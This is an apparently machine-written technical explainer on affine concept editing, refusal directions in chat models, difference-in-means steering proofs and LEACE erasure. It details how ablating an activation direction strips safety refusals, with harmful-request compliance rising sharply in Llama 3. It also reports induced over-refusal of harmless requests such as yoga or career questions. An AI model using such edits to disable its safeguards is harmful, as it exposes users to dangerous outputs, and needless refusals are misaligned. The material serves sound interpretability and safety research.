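# Affine concept editing and the claim that refusal in language models is an affine function

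## How editing activations changes when a model refuses

Affine concept editing (ACE) changes how a language model behaves by altering numbers inside it while it runs, with no further training. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) proposed it in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* and tested it on refusal, in which a chatbot turns down a request. All three worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. In a post on its blog a year earlier, Belrose had proved that one easily computed direction is the best one to edit along in the worst case. In the 2024 paper, the three researchers use the same direction and also consider where along it "no refusal" lies.

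The ACE paper builds on a result published a few months earlier, that a single direction controls refusal in many chat models, but disputes an assumption behind it.

### Activation vectors and the refusal direction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list that represents one token at one layer is called an activation vector. It is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

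In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps of layer $l$ for the token at position $i$ as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

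The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second step (MLP, a small neural network) works on one token at a time. The running total is a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a change at one layer reaches all the later ones. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token.

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. When the chat model declines an instruction, it gives a refusal, usually a stock phrase such as "I cannot help with that".

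To find where refusal shows up in the activations, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They record the activation vector at the same layer and the same token position each time, typically just after the request ends and before the answer begins. Then they average each set. With $r^+$ for the harmful average and $r^-$ for the harmless one, the difference in means is

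$$r = r^+ - r^-.$$

The subtraction largely cancels what the two sets have in common, such as being short English instructions. It leaves an arrow from the typical harmless activation to the typical harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful prompts from three safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

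The usual name for this arrow, "the refusal direction", slightly overstates what is known about it. The model refuses the same prompts that are harmful, so the averages alone cannot separate harm from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger". They also compared four chat models with their base versions, which do not refuse anything, and found that harmful prompts already scored high on the direction in the base versions. They interpret this to mean that safety training repurposed an existing representation.

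### Adding the direction and removing it

Activation addition shifts an activation vector $v$ by a multiple of $r$:

$$v' = v + \alpha r.$$

Every activation moves the same distance in the same direction, so their relative positions don't change. A positive $\alpha$ moves them towards the harmful average and a negative $\alpha$ away from it.

ACE's main point of comparison is contrastive activation addition (CAA). In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed $r$ from pairs of multiple-choice prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. Refusal was one of seven behaviours they tested. On held-out questions, the unsteered 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the refusing answer an average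 probability of 0.78. This rose to 0.86 with $\alpha = 1$ and fell to 0.56 with $\alpha = -1$. Larger multipliers degraded the quality of free-form text. According to Arditi and colleagues, the CAA vector changed refusal in multiple-choice settings but not in long-form generation.

Directional ablation works differently. Any activation splits into a part parallel to $r$ and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part is the projection

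$$\mathrm{proj}_r(v) = \frac{r \cdot v}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r,$$

and ablation subtracts it:

$$v' = v - \mathrm{proj}_r(v).$$

Each point moves parallel to $r$ onto the flat surface that passes through the origin at right angles to $r$. This sets the activation's component along $r$ to zero, whatever its starting value. Only the direction of $r$ now matters, no longer its length, and there is no strength to choose.

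Adding the same vector to the activations for every prompt leaves harmful and harmless prompts as far apart as before, whereas ablation removes any difference between them along $r$. Ablation is therefore the more natural way to get the same behaviour on every prompt, provided that zero is a sensible value for that component of the activations.

### One direction in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested both edits on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference in means at every layer and several token positions. They kept the vector that best suppressed refusal on a separate validation set, among those that could also induce refusal and whose removal barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts.

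They ran two experiments with this vector. In the first, they gave the model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and ablated the direction at every token position and every layer, after both the attention and MLP steps, so that the model could never represent it. In the second, they gave the model 100 harmless Alpaca instructions and added $r$ at every token position in a single layer. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a second model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether the answers were safe.

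Removing the direction (ablation) sharply reduced refusal in all 13 models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of answers judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that the information could be dangerous. These two effects are why the paper's title calls refusal "mediated" by the direction.

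Ablation did little damage to the models' other abilities. On three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, 11 of the 13 models stayed within the margin of error of their original scores after a weight change mathematically equivalent to ablation. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was an exception, and every model scored lower on it.

Arditi and colleagues chose the vector from a set of candidates for its effect, which limits what the result establishes. They describe the work as "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to find the direction. Their results also give some reason to think that the direction is not the whole mechanism. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), the ablated 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 carried out 62.9% of the harmful requests in another test set. With the default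 system prompt, which asks for safe answers, it carried out 4.4%. The Qwen models showed no such gap.

Later work has narrowed the claim further. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, including incomplete questions and requests beyond its abilities. Many of the directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Yet adding any of them raised refusal in much the same way on both harmful and benign prompts. Removal had less uniform effects, as ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but the model still refused about 30 to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety sets.

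Other retests also find limits to editing a single direction. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablating one direction cut the refusal of harmful prompts from 68% to 20%. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that written-out reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal in a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on varied refusal openings can make ablation less effective. A single direction is therefore a good first approximation for safety refusals in ordinary chat models, but a poorer one elsewhere.

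None of these complaints is the one that ACE makes. Marshall and colleagues accept the direction and object to the zero.

### Why zero should mean "no refusal"

Ablation sets every activation's component along $r$ to zero, but that component isn't necessarily zero for harmless prompts. The definition of $r$ uses only the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which would be the same even if both means were far from the origin.

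In a discussion of the result on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, Arditi gave a reason to expect that setting the projection onto the refusal direction to zero would work. Arditi wrote that this projection is approximately zero for most harmless prompts and strongly positive for harmful ones. This pattern led the team to try ablation, and they thought it was one reason ablation worked so much better than subtracting $r$.

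This is a claim that anyone with access to a model's activations can check. Write the position of an activation along $r$ as

$$c(v) = \frac{r \cdot v}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

In these units the harmful average is exactly 1 above the harmless average, because $r$ is the difference between them. The assumption is that the position of the harmless average, $c(r^-)$, is close to 0 compared with that gap. Two invented models illustrate why the assumption matters. It holds in model A but not in model B, where both averages are three units higher.

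| Average position along $r$ | Unedited | After subtracting $r$ | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, harmless prompts | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Model A, harmful prompts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, harmless prompts | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Model B, harmful prompts | 4 | 3 | 0 |

In model A, ablation is close to ideal. It moves harmful prompts to where harmless ones already are and leaves the harmless ones alone, whereas subtraction moves harmless prompts down into a region outside the model's normal range of activations. In model B, subtraction works better. It still moves harmful prompts to the harmless average, whereas ablation moves both kinds of prompt by three units or more, several times the distance between them, into a region that the later layers may not be able to use.

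The models that Arditi and colleagues studied look like model A. In their plots for four of these models, harmless prompts have a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction and harmful prompts have a much higher one. The side effects of the edits are also consistent with model A. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, subtracting $r$ and ablation both cut refusal to 0.01. But the model's prediction error on its own answers to harmless instructions rose from 0.195 to 0.441 after subtraction, and only to 0.213 after ablation. This error was higher after subtraction than after ablation in all 13 models, though the same was not true for every other text they tried.

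The near-zero projection was observed in 13 models, all of them transformers, and could fail in a model with a different design or different training. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, note that harmless prompts may carry some baseline amount of whatever $r$ encodes, which ablation also deletes. Marshall and colleagues object more generally that the linear picture "assumes without justification" that the origin is a meaningful default. They argue that typical activations are often far from the origin and that the typical level of most behaviours in a network is not zero.

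The two methods are harder to compare because they edit different numbers of layers. Arditi's team ablates the direction at every layer, which is a heavier intervention than the single-layer edit that Marshall and colleagues use. Arditi said the team chose this for simplicity, because if the model can never represent the direction, any change in behaviour must come from removing it. In the smallest Qwen model, ablating at a few middle layers worked about as well as ablating at all of them.

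The word "affine" in the ACE paper's title names the alternative to a fixed zero. A linear function has no constant term, so an input of zero gives an output of zero; an affine function may add a constant. Converting inches to centimetres is linear, while converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is affine, because 0 °C is 32 °F. The position $c(v)$ above is a linear function of the activation, and its zero is at the origin whether or not any prompt ever lands near it. Measuring from the harmless average instead gives

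$$a(v) = \frac{r \cdot v}{\lVert r \rVert^2} - \frac{r \cdot r^-}{\lVert r \rVert^2},$$

which is affine. It equals 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful average in every model, including model B. ACE sets this quantity, where ablation sets $c(v)$ to zero.

The two functions differ by a constant, $c(r^-)$, which varies by model and layer. When it is close to zero, ablation at one layer and ACE set to "no refusal" change an activation in almost the same way. Distinguishing the two accounts therefore requires a model in which the constant is far from zero.

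## The proof that the difference in means is the worst-case best direction

Activation addition, ablation and ACE all edit along the difference in means. Researchers mostly justify that choice by its results, but in 2023 Belrose gave a mathematical reason for it on the EleutherAI blog. The argument starts from the worry that the examples being averaged may be labelled wrongly, or that the model may use a concept that is only related to the labelled one. In the refusal experiments, for instance, the labels mark harm rather than refusal.

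Belrose treats the model's own concept as a linear readout, a score

$$\eta(x) = \beta \cdot x + \alpha$$

that is high when the concept is present. Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\beta$ a list of weights and $\alpha$ a constant. An additive edit moves $x$ to $x + au$, where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $a$ is the strength, so it changes the score by $a(u \cdot \beta)$. Anyone who knew $\beta$ would simply point $u$ along it. Since nobody does, Belrose looks for the $u$ with the best worst case over every $\beta$ that fits the labels at all.

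### Which readouts fit the labels

Let $Z$ be 1 for examples labelled as showing the concept and 0 for the rest. A loss $\mathcal{L}(\eta, z)$ is the penalty for giving the score $\eta$ to an example with label $z$. Three definitions make "fits the labels" precise.

The *trivially attainable loss* is the lowest expected loss of a predictor that ignores its input and gives every example the same score:

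$$\mathcal{L}_\tau = \inf_{\alpha} \, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\alpha, Z)].$$

An *admissible* predictor is a linear one whose expected loss is strictly lower than the trivially attainable loss $\mathcal{L}_\tau$. A loss is *monotonic* if raising the score never increases the penalty on an example labelled 1 and never decreases it on an example labelled 0. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, is monotonic. With equal numbers of each label, always answering "50%" gives its trivially attainable loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so any linear predictor with a lower loss is admissible.

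Belrose's main assumption is that the model's readout is admissible for our labels, meaning that it does better on them than a constant guess. This requirement is weak enough that labels with many errors can meet it. If the labels have nothing to do with the concept the model uses, the assumption fails and the theorems give no assurance.

### The three theorems

Belrose writes the difference in means, the $r$ of the refusal papers, as $\delta$.

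**Theorem 1.** If a readout is admissible for a convex monotonic loss, then $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$.

Suppose instead that $\beta \cdot \delta \le 0$. This product is the average score of the examples labelled 1 minus the average score of those labelled 0, so the readout scores the first group no higher than the second. Write $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the two averages and $m$ for the average over all examples. Then

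$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X), Z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(m_Z, Z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(m, Z)] \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_\tau.$$

The first step replaces each example's score with the average for its label. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so the expected loss cannot rise. The second step replaces both averages with $m$. Because $m_1 \le m \le m_0$, this can only raise the scores of examples labelled 1 and lower those of examples labelled 0, so a monotonic loss cannot rise here either. All the examples now have the same score, and no constant predictor has a loss below $\mathcal{L}_\tau$. The original readout therefore did no better than a constant and was not admissible.

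**Theorem 2.** If $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$, then some positive multiple of $\beta$, with a suitable constant $\alpha$, is admissible.

Start from the best constant predictor and blend in a small amount $c$ of $\beta$, so that the score becomes $c\,\beta \cdot x + \alpha$. At $c = 0$, the expected loss changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{P}(Z=1)\, \mathcal{L}_\eta(\alpha, 1)\, (\beta \cdot \delta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\eta$ is the slope of the loss as the score rises. For cross-entropy this slope is negative on examples labelled 1, so a slightly positive $c$ already brings the loss below $\mathcal{L}_\tau$. The argument needs a smooth loss. The hinge loss used in support vector machines has a corner, so Theorem 1 covers it but this proof does not.

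Together, the two theorems show that the labels limit $\beta$ to directions less than 90 degrees from $\delta$ but don't rule out any of those directions.

**Theorem 3.** Among directions of length 1, the one that maximises the worst case of $u \cdot \beta$ over all admissible readouts is $u^* = \delta / \lVert \delta \rVert$.

Split $\beta$ into a part along $\delta$ and a part $\beta_\perp$ at right angles to it:

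$$u \cdot \beta = b\,(u \cdot \delta) + u \cdot \beta_\perp.$$

Theorem 1 implies that $b$ is positive. If $u$ has any component orthogonal to $\delta$, some admissible readout has a large enough component in the opposite direction to make the total negative. The second term vanishes for every readout only when $u$ lies exactly along $\delta$. Belrose's version lets $\beta_\perp$ grow without limit, which is slightly more than Theorem 2 allows, since that theorem lets the direction of $\beta$ vary but not its size. The conclusion still holds, because one admissible readout with a negative total is enough to rule out a direction.

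A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let $\delta = (2, 0)$, so that $u^* = (1, 0)$, and let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ be a rival edit direction, also of length 1. The table gives the change in the model's score from an edit of strength 1 for three possible hidden readouts $\beta$, all of which satisfy $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$.

| Hidden readout $\beta$ | Edit along $\delta$ | Edit along $u$ |
|---|---|---|
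| (1, −1) | +1 | −0.2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | +0.6 | +1 |
| (0.01, −1) | +0.01 | −0.794 |

The rival edit moves the model in the wrong direction under the first readout. It works better than the edit along $\delta$ under the second, because it happens to match that readout exactly. The effect of the edit along $\delta$ is never negative.

### What the guarantee is worth

The third readout in the table is nearly perpendicular to $\delta$, so the edit along $\delta$ barely moves it. Theorem 2 allows readouts that are even closer to perpendicular, and admissible readouts can also be arbitrarily small, so the guaranteed gain is zero. The theorem does guarantee that an edit along $\delta$ moves every admissible readout the right way, even if only slightly, and $\delta$ is the only direction with this property.

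The case for $\delta$ depends on knowing almost nothing else about the readout, and more knowledge could favour another direction. For example, if we knew that $\beta$ had length 1 and lay between 30 and 60 degrees from $\delta$ on one particular side, an edit at 45 degrees on that side would gain at least about 0.97 per unit of strength, while an edit along $\delta$ could gain as little as 0.5.

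The linear readout is a bigger idealisation, because the layers after the edit are not linear. A linear approximation holds for a small enough change to any one activation, but its $\beta$ may differ from prompt to prompt, and steering edits are often large. The theorems also concern the true class averages, which researchers estimate from a limited number of prompts.

Belrose measures an edit by how far it moves the activation and ignores what else it changes. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure those other changes for the vectors that directly set a model's output probabilities. Assuming the readout is known, they prove that adding $\beta$ itself is generally not the least disruptive way to change the concept. When they used a readout to turn verbs into the third person in Gemma 3 4B, plain addition shifted much of the probability to unrelated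 words such as "to". Their alternative, which adds in a transformed space, moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains". Side effects are also broad enough to need systematic measurement. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tracks how steering one behaviour changes others across a set of 67, using about 128,000 generated texts per model.

Other proofs show that the same vector is optimal by different criteria. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. They show that the average difference is the single shift that brings the activations without the behaviour closest to their counterparts with it, by mean squared error. *Representation Surgery* (2024) contains a similar least-squares result for affine edits. These proofs are about matching activations,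 so they need no assumption about a readout, but they don't establish whether the model's behaviour will change accordingly.

### Editing, reading and prompting in experiments

Belrose wrote the post partly to explain a new experiment from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which looked for a direction in Llama 2 models that separates true statements from false ones. They computed directions from one kind of statement, such as which country a city is in, then added or subtracted them while the model judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as it judges real true ones, or the reverse.

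The difference in means beat the other directions in seven of eight conditions. The gap was wide in the 13-billion-parameter model. With directions computed from the city statements, the difference in means scored 0.77 at making false statements pass as true, against 0.13 for logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the same comparison gave 0.58 against 0.55, and logistic regression scored higher in the opposite edit, 0.99 to 0.89. Puzzlingly, a direction computed from nonfactual text with likely or unlikely last words scored 0.70 in the smaller model, though it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suspect that probable and true statements coincided too often in the test set.

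All these directions classified the test statements about equally well, so accuracy at reading a concept did not predict success at editing it. Marks and Tegmark suggest that when a second feature partly overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the interference, which helps it classify examples but moves it away from the direction along which truth varies. To classify new examples from the same source, they tilt the difference in means $\delta$ similarly, to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of activations within each class. For editing, they use $\delta$ unchanged. In a later test of ablation, the most discriminative direction was the worst one to remove.

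The difference in means often gives nearly the same direction as other methods. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares it with logistic regression for compassion and finds average cosine similarities of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the average was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also finds that a method that accounts for the spread of each class can give a different direction from the difference in means.

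Im and Li's experiments favour the difference in means more clearly. They steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, and the difference in means worked best for all seven. For refusal, it raised the average probability of the target answer to 87.5%, compared with 79.2% for a classifier's direction and 64.5% for the main axis of variation among the pairs. Some of the gap may come from vector length, since the classifier's vector can be too short and they multiplied each vector by at most 3. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) controls for length. Steering with the difference in means produced an average gain of 0.124 on held-out examples, while other vectors of the same length, and vectors computed from shuffled labels, produced almost none. So the vector's direction clearly matters, though other directions might work equally well.

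Even with a good direction, activation steering isn't necessarily the best way to control a model. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, used two Gemma 2 models to compare methods of detecting a concept in text and of getting the model to include it in an answer. Difference in means was among the best at detection. At steering, asking for the concept in the prompt beat every other method, and fine-tuning came second. A judge model rated each answer for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, so an edit that forced the concept in but made the answer worse scored badly. The concepts were mostly topics, such as baseball, so the ranking may not hold for refusal.

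Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revisited sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features. These had done poorly on AxBench, but with better-chosen features they came close to a fine-tuning baseline, though still behind prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt, unlike activation addition, changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They then trained a steering method to set the strength for each token, and it compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. Belrose's theorem gives a direction but does not determine the strength.

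### From adding to erasing

The theorem covers edits that push a concept up or down. Erasing a concept is a different task, and a sequel on the EleutherAI blog solves it for the case where the label of every example is known. The goal is to change the activations as little as possible, in mean squared distance, until no linear classifier can predict the label better than chance. For a concept with two values, the answer again uses only the difference in means:

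$$X' = X - \delta\,\bigl(Z - \mathbb{P}(Z=1)\bigr).$$

If half the examples show the concept, each of them moves back by $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta$ and each of the others moves forward by $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta$. If only a quarter show it, they move back by $\tfrac{3}{4}\delta$ and the rest move forward by $\tfrac{1}{4}\delta$. Either way, both group averages move to the overall average, which does not change. By Theorem 1, no linear readout can then do better than a constant. Individual examples keep their differences along $\delta$, whereas ablation removes all differences in that direction.

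This method, called oracle LEACE, makes edits that depend on the label, so it can leave a trace of the label that a nonlinear network can detect. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The post recommends oracle LEACE mainly for models whose weights stay fixed. For other uses, it recommends ordinary LEACE, which needs no labels once fitted.

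Ablation also needs no labels at run time, and it too can be optimal. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that projecting out the difference in means is the smallest affine edit that removes all linear information about a concept, provided that the activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. If their mean has a nonzero component along $\delta$, the smallest edit has a constant term that plain ablation lacks.

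## Affine concept editing: derivation and the authors' experiments

Like the smallest erasing edit, ACE adds a constant term to the projection. The constant in the smallest edit keeps activations close to their original values, while the constant in ACE sets them to a chosen level of the behaviour.

### Deriving the edit

Marshall and colleagues start from a reference point $v_0$, an activation that stands for some standard level of the behaviour. Any activation $v$ equals $v_0$ plus a displacement $\Delta v = v - v_0$. This displacement splits into a part perpendicular to $r$ and a part parallel to it:

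$$v = v_0 + \mathrm{proj}_r^{\perp}(\Delta v) + \alpha r.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position of $v$ along $r$, measured from $v_0$. To steer the model, keep the perpendicular part and replace $\alpha$ with a value of your choice. From here on, $\alpha$ means this chosen value. Written in terms of the original activation, the edit is

$$v' = v - \mathrm{proj}_r(v) + \mathrm{proj}_r(v_0) + \alpha r.$$

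Only the component of $v_0$ along $r$ appears in the formula, so the rest of the reference point doesn't matter. Two choices remain: that component and the length of $r$, which so far is only known to lie along $r^+ - r^-$. Marshall and colleagues settle both by requiring that the edited activations average $r^-$ at $\alpha = 0$ and $r^+$ at $\alpha = 1$. Comparing components along $r$ gives

$$\mathrm{proj}_r(v_0) = \mathrm{proj}_r(r^-), \qquad \mathrm{proj}_r(v_0) + r = \mathrm{proj}_r(r^+).$$

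Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $r = r^+ - r^-$, the full difference in means with its original length. The result is ACE:

$$v' = v - \mathrm{proj}_r(v) + \mathrm{proj}_r(r^-) + \alpha r.$$

The derivation uses only components along $r$, but the requirement applies to whole averages. The edit meets it in full for prompts like those in the two sets, because $r^+$ and $r^-$ differ only along $r$ and so agree in every perpendicular direction. For other kinds of prompt, such as long documents or code, the edited average matches the target along $r$ but may differ from it in other directions.

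The formula also has a shorter form. With $a(v)$ for the position of an activation measured from the harmless average, as before, ACE is

$$v' = v + (\alpha - a(v))\, r.$$

This is activation addition with a strength that depends on the activation. The added vector is zero when a prompt's activation is already at the target, and it is larger the farther the activation is from the target.

### Ablation and addition on the same scale

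Ablation is the special case in which the last two terms of ACE cancel, which happens at

$$\alpha = -\frac{r \cdot r^-}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

When this value is 0, ablation is equivalent to ACE set to "no refusal". Otherwise, ablation moves every activation to an arbitrary level of refusal.

This example uses two-dimensional activations with $r^- = (4, 1)$ and $r^+ = (6, 1)$, so $r = (2, 0)$. The table shows the result of applying each edit to the activation $(5.5, 3)$ and to the harmless average. Positions are measured from the harmless average in units of $r$.

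| Edit | $(5.5, 3)$ becomes | $(4, 1)$ becomes | Positions along $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5.5, 3) | (4, 1) | 0.75 and 0 |
| Add $r$ | (7.5, 3) | (6, 1) | 1.75 and 1 |
| Subtract $r$ | (3.5, 3) | (2, 1) | −0.25 and −1 |
| Ablation | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | −2 and −2 |
| ACE, $\alpha = 0$ | (4, 3) | (4, 1) | 0 and 0 |
| ACE, $\alpha = 1$ | (6, 3) | (6, 1) | 1 and 1 |

An activation's position after addition depends on where it started. Ablation and ACE each move the two activations to a single position, but ablation moves them to −2, which is twice as far below the harmless average as the harmful average is above it.

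### An earlier use of the α = 1 edit

Marshall and colleagues write that Arditi's team partly addressed the limits of ablation by adding $r$ back afterwards. In the example, that would turn $(5.5, 3)$ into $(2, 3)$, at position −1. This is below the harmless average, so it would be an odd way to induce refusal. In their paper, Arditi and colleagues instead induce refusal by adding $r$ without ablating first.

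They had used yet another edit when they first announced the result, before the paper came out. To make a model refuse harmless instructions, they set the component along $r$ to its average value on harmful prompts:

$$v' = v - \mathrm{proj}_r(v) + \mathrm{proj}_r(r^+).$$

Since $\mathrm{proj}_r(r^+) = \mathrm{proj}_r(r^-) + r$, this edit is ACE at $\alpha = 1$. They applied it at every token in a single layer, as ACE was later applied. To remove refusal, however, they used ordinary ablation, which sets the component along $r$ to zero instead of to a measured value.

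A reader asked whether a simpler formula for inducing refusal would have been much less effective. Arditi replied that it was "about the same", because harmless prompts have almost no component along $r$ to remove. The team therefore had little reason to keep the more careful edit for those models. ACE adds a measured target for removing refusal and a single scale for both removing and inducing it.

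### LEACE, the other affine edit

LEACE, the label-free relative of the oracle method described above, is also affine. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that linear classifiers can do no better than chance at predicting a concept if and only if all the class averages are equal. An affine edit $Pv + b$ makes them equal whenever the matrix $P$ maps the difference in means to zero, for any constant $b$.

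So ablation, LEACE and ACE at any fixed $\alpha$ all erase the linear information about the two classes completely. They differ in where they leave the activations, and erasure alone gives no reason to prefer one place to another. LEACE, like its oracle version, chooses the smallest edit. Its general formula uses the covariance between activations and labels, which, as EleutherAI showed, is a multiple of the difference in means when the concept has two values. When the covariance matrix is invertible, the formula then reduces to

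$$v' = v - \frac{r \cdot \Sigma^{-1}(v - \mu)}{r \cdot \Sigma^{-1} r}\, r,$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all examples and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together.

LEACE therefore moves an activation only along $r$, as ACE does, but it measures from the overall average. If the activations vary equally in every direction, LEACE is the same as ACE with $\alpha$ set to the share of harmful examples. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, $\alpha$ is 0.5, halfway between the two averages. This is a reasonable place to put an activation to hide which class it came from, but a strange one for turning refusal off.

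The covariance matters when other coordinates of the activation help predict the component along $r$. In an example from *LEACE*, the first coordinate $x_1$ and the label $z$ are independent and each is 1 or −1, while the second coordinate is $x_1 + z$. The difference in means lies along the second coordinate. Ablation sets that coordinate to zero, which produces a mean squared change of 2. LEACE sets it to $x_1$, which removes the label, keeps everything else, and produces a mean squared change of 1.

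Gaintseva and colleagues proved that ablation is the smallest edit, and so equal to LEACE, under conditions that are stricter than necessary. By the formula above, the two edits agree if $\mu$ has no component along $r$ and $r$ is a principal axis of the covariance. Real activations may not satisfy even these weaker conditions.

The methods can differ greatly in practice. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while a purely linear projection, which is the same as ablation for a two-valued concept, raised it to 3.24. Predicting tokens from their frequency alone gives an error of 2.90. The projection lacks both the constant term and the covariance correction, so the experiment doesn't show which omission caused the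 extra error.

Belrose already had such results when suggesting LEACE to Arditi's team, soon after they announced the refusal direction. Belrose expected it to work at least as well as their projection because it would disturb the activations less. Arditi agreed that in theory it should be "more surgical" but had not tried it, and added that the simple projection already did little harm and had the advantage of needing no covariance estimate.

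The ACE paper, which Belrose co-authored, later reported that in preliminary experiments LEACE and similar techniques did not improve control over refusal and were "actively detrimental in many cases". Marshall and colleagues give no numbers or explanation. One plausible cause is a poor covariance estimate. An activation in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 4,096 numbers, so its covariance matrix has more than 8 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate accurately from a few hundred prompts. LEACE can also lengthen activations, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the part-of-speech experiments, this made the activations of some models grow without limit until the researchers blended LEACE with an orthogonal projection.

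LEACE-style edits have done better elsewhere. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the covariance from 50,000 samples and tried to turn toxicity into helpfulness in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. At the highest strength they tested, the origin-based edit barely changed toxicity (0.380, against 0.371 unedited) and cut a score for handling unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11. A version built on LEACE lowered toxicity slightly, to 0.346, and kept the unrelated score at 8.47. Their own method, MidSteer, which maps one concept onto another instead of reversing a single concept, lowered toxicity to 0.281 with an unrelated score of 8.48. They edited every attention layer and studied a different behaviour, so their results don't contradict the finding on refusal, but they do suggest that LEACE's poor results there may be due more to the set-up than to the method.

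### Standardized steering on ten models

Marshall and colleagues want ACE to have a property they call standardization. A steering method is standardized if its parameter determines how strongly the model shows the behaviour, regardless of the prompt. They also require that setting the parameter to 1 produce the behaviour and setting it to 0 prevent it.

Addition can't satisfy this definition for refusal, because at $\alpha = 0$ it does nothing, and an unedited chat model refuses some prompts and answers others. Ablation treats all prompts alike but has only one setting. The authors accept that standardization isn't always desirable, since someone who only wants to nudge a model may prefer addition. A perfectly standardized edit gives complete control over refusal, but at any fixed setting it removes the distinction between harmful and harmless requests that refusal training is meant to create,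 so it is a poor way to make refusals more accurate.

They tested ACE on ten open-weight models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of requests that chat models should decline, and harmless ones from Alpaca. They computed the steering vector at the last token of the prompt and applied the edit to every token at the output of one layer, so that no information could bypass it. They picked a layer near the middle of each model by looking at the steered answers. Editing at a badly chosen layer had no effect or produced nonsense. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was given five worked examples and judged whether each answer was a refusal.

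Their main comparison is between ACE and addition on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Two sample prompts were a question about changing careers and a harmful request. With addition, the model answered the career question and refused the harmful request at $\alpha = 0$, and refused both at $\alpha = 1$. With ACE, it answered both at $\alpha = 0$ and refused both at $\alpha = 1$, declining the career question by saying it could not give personal advice.

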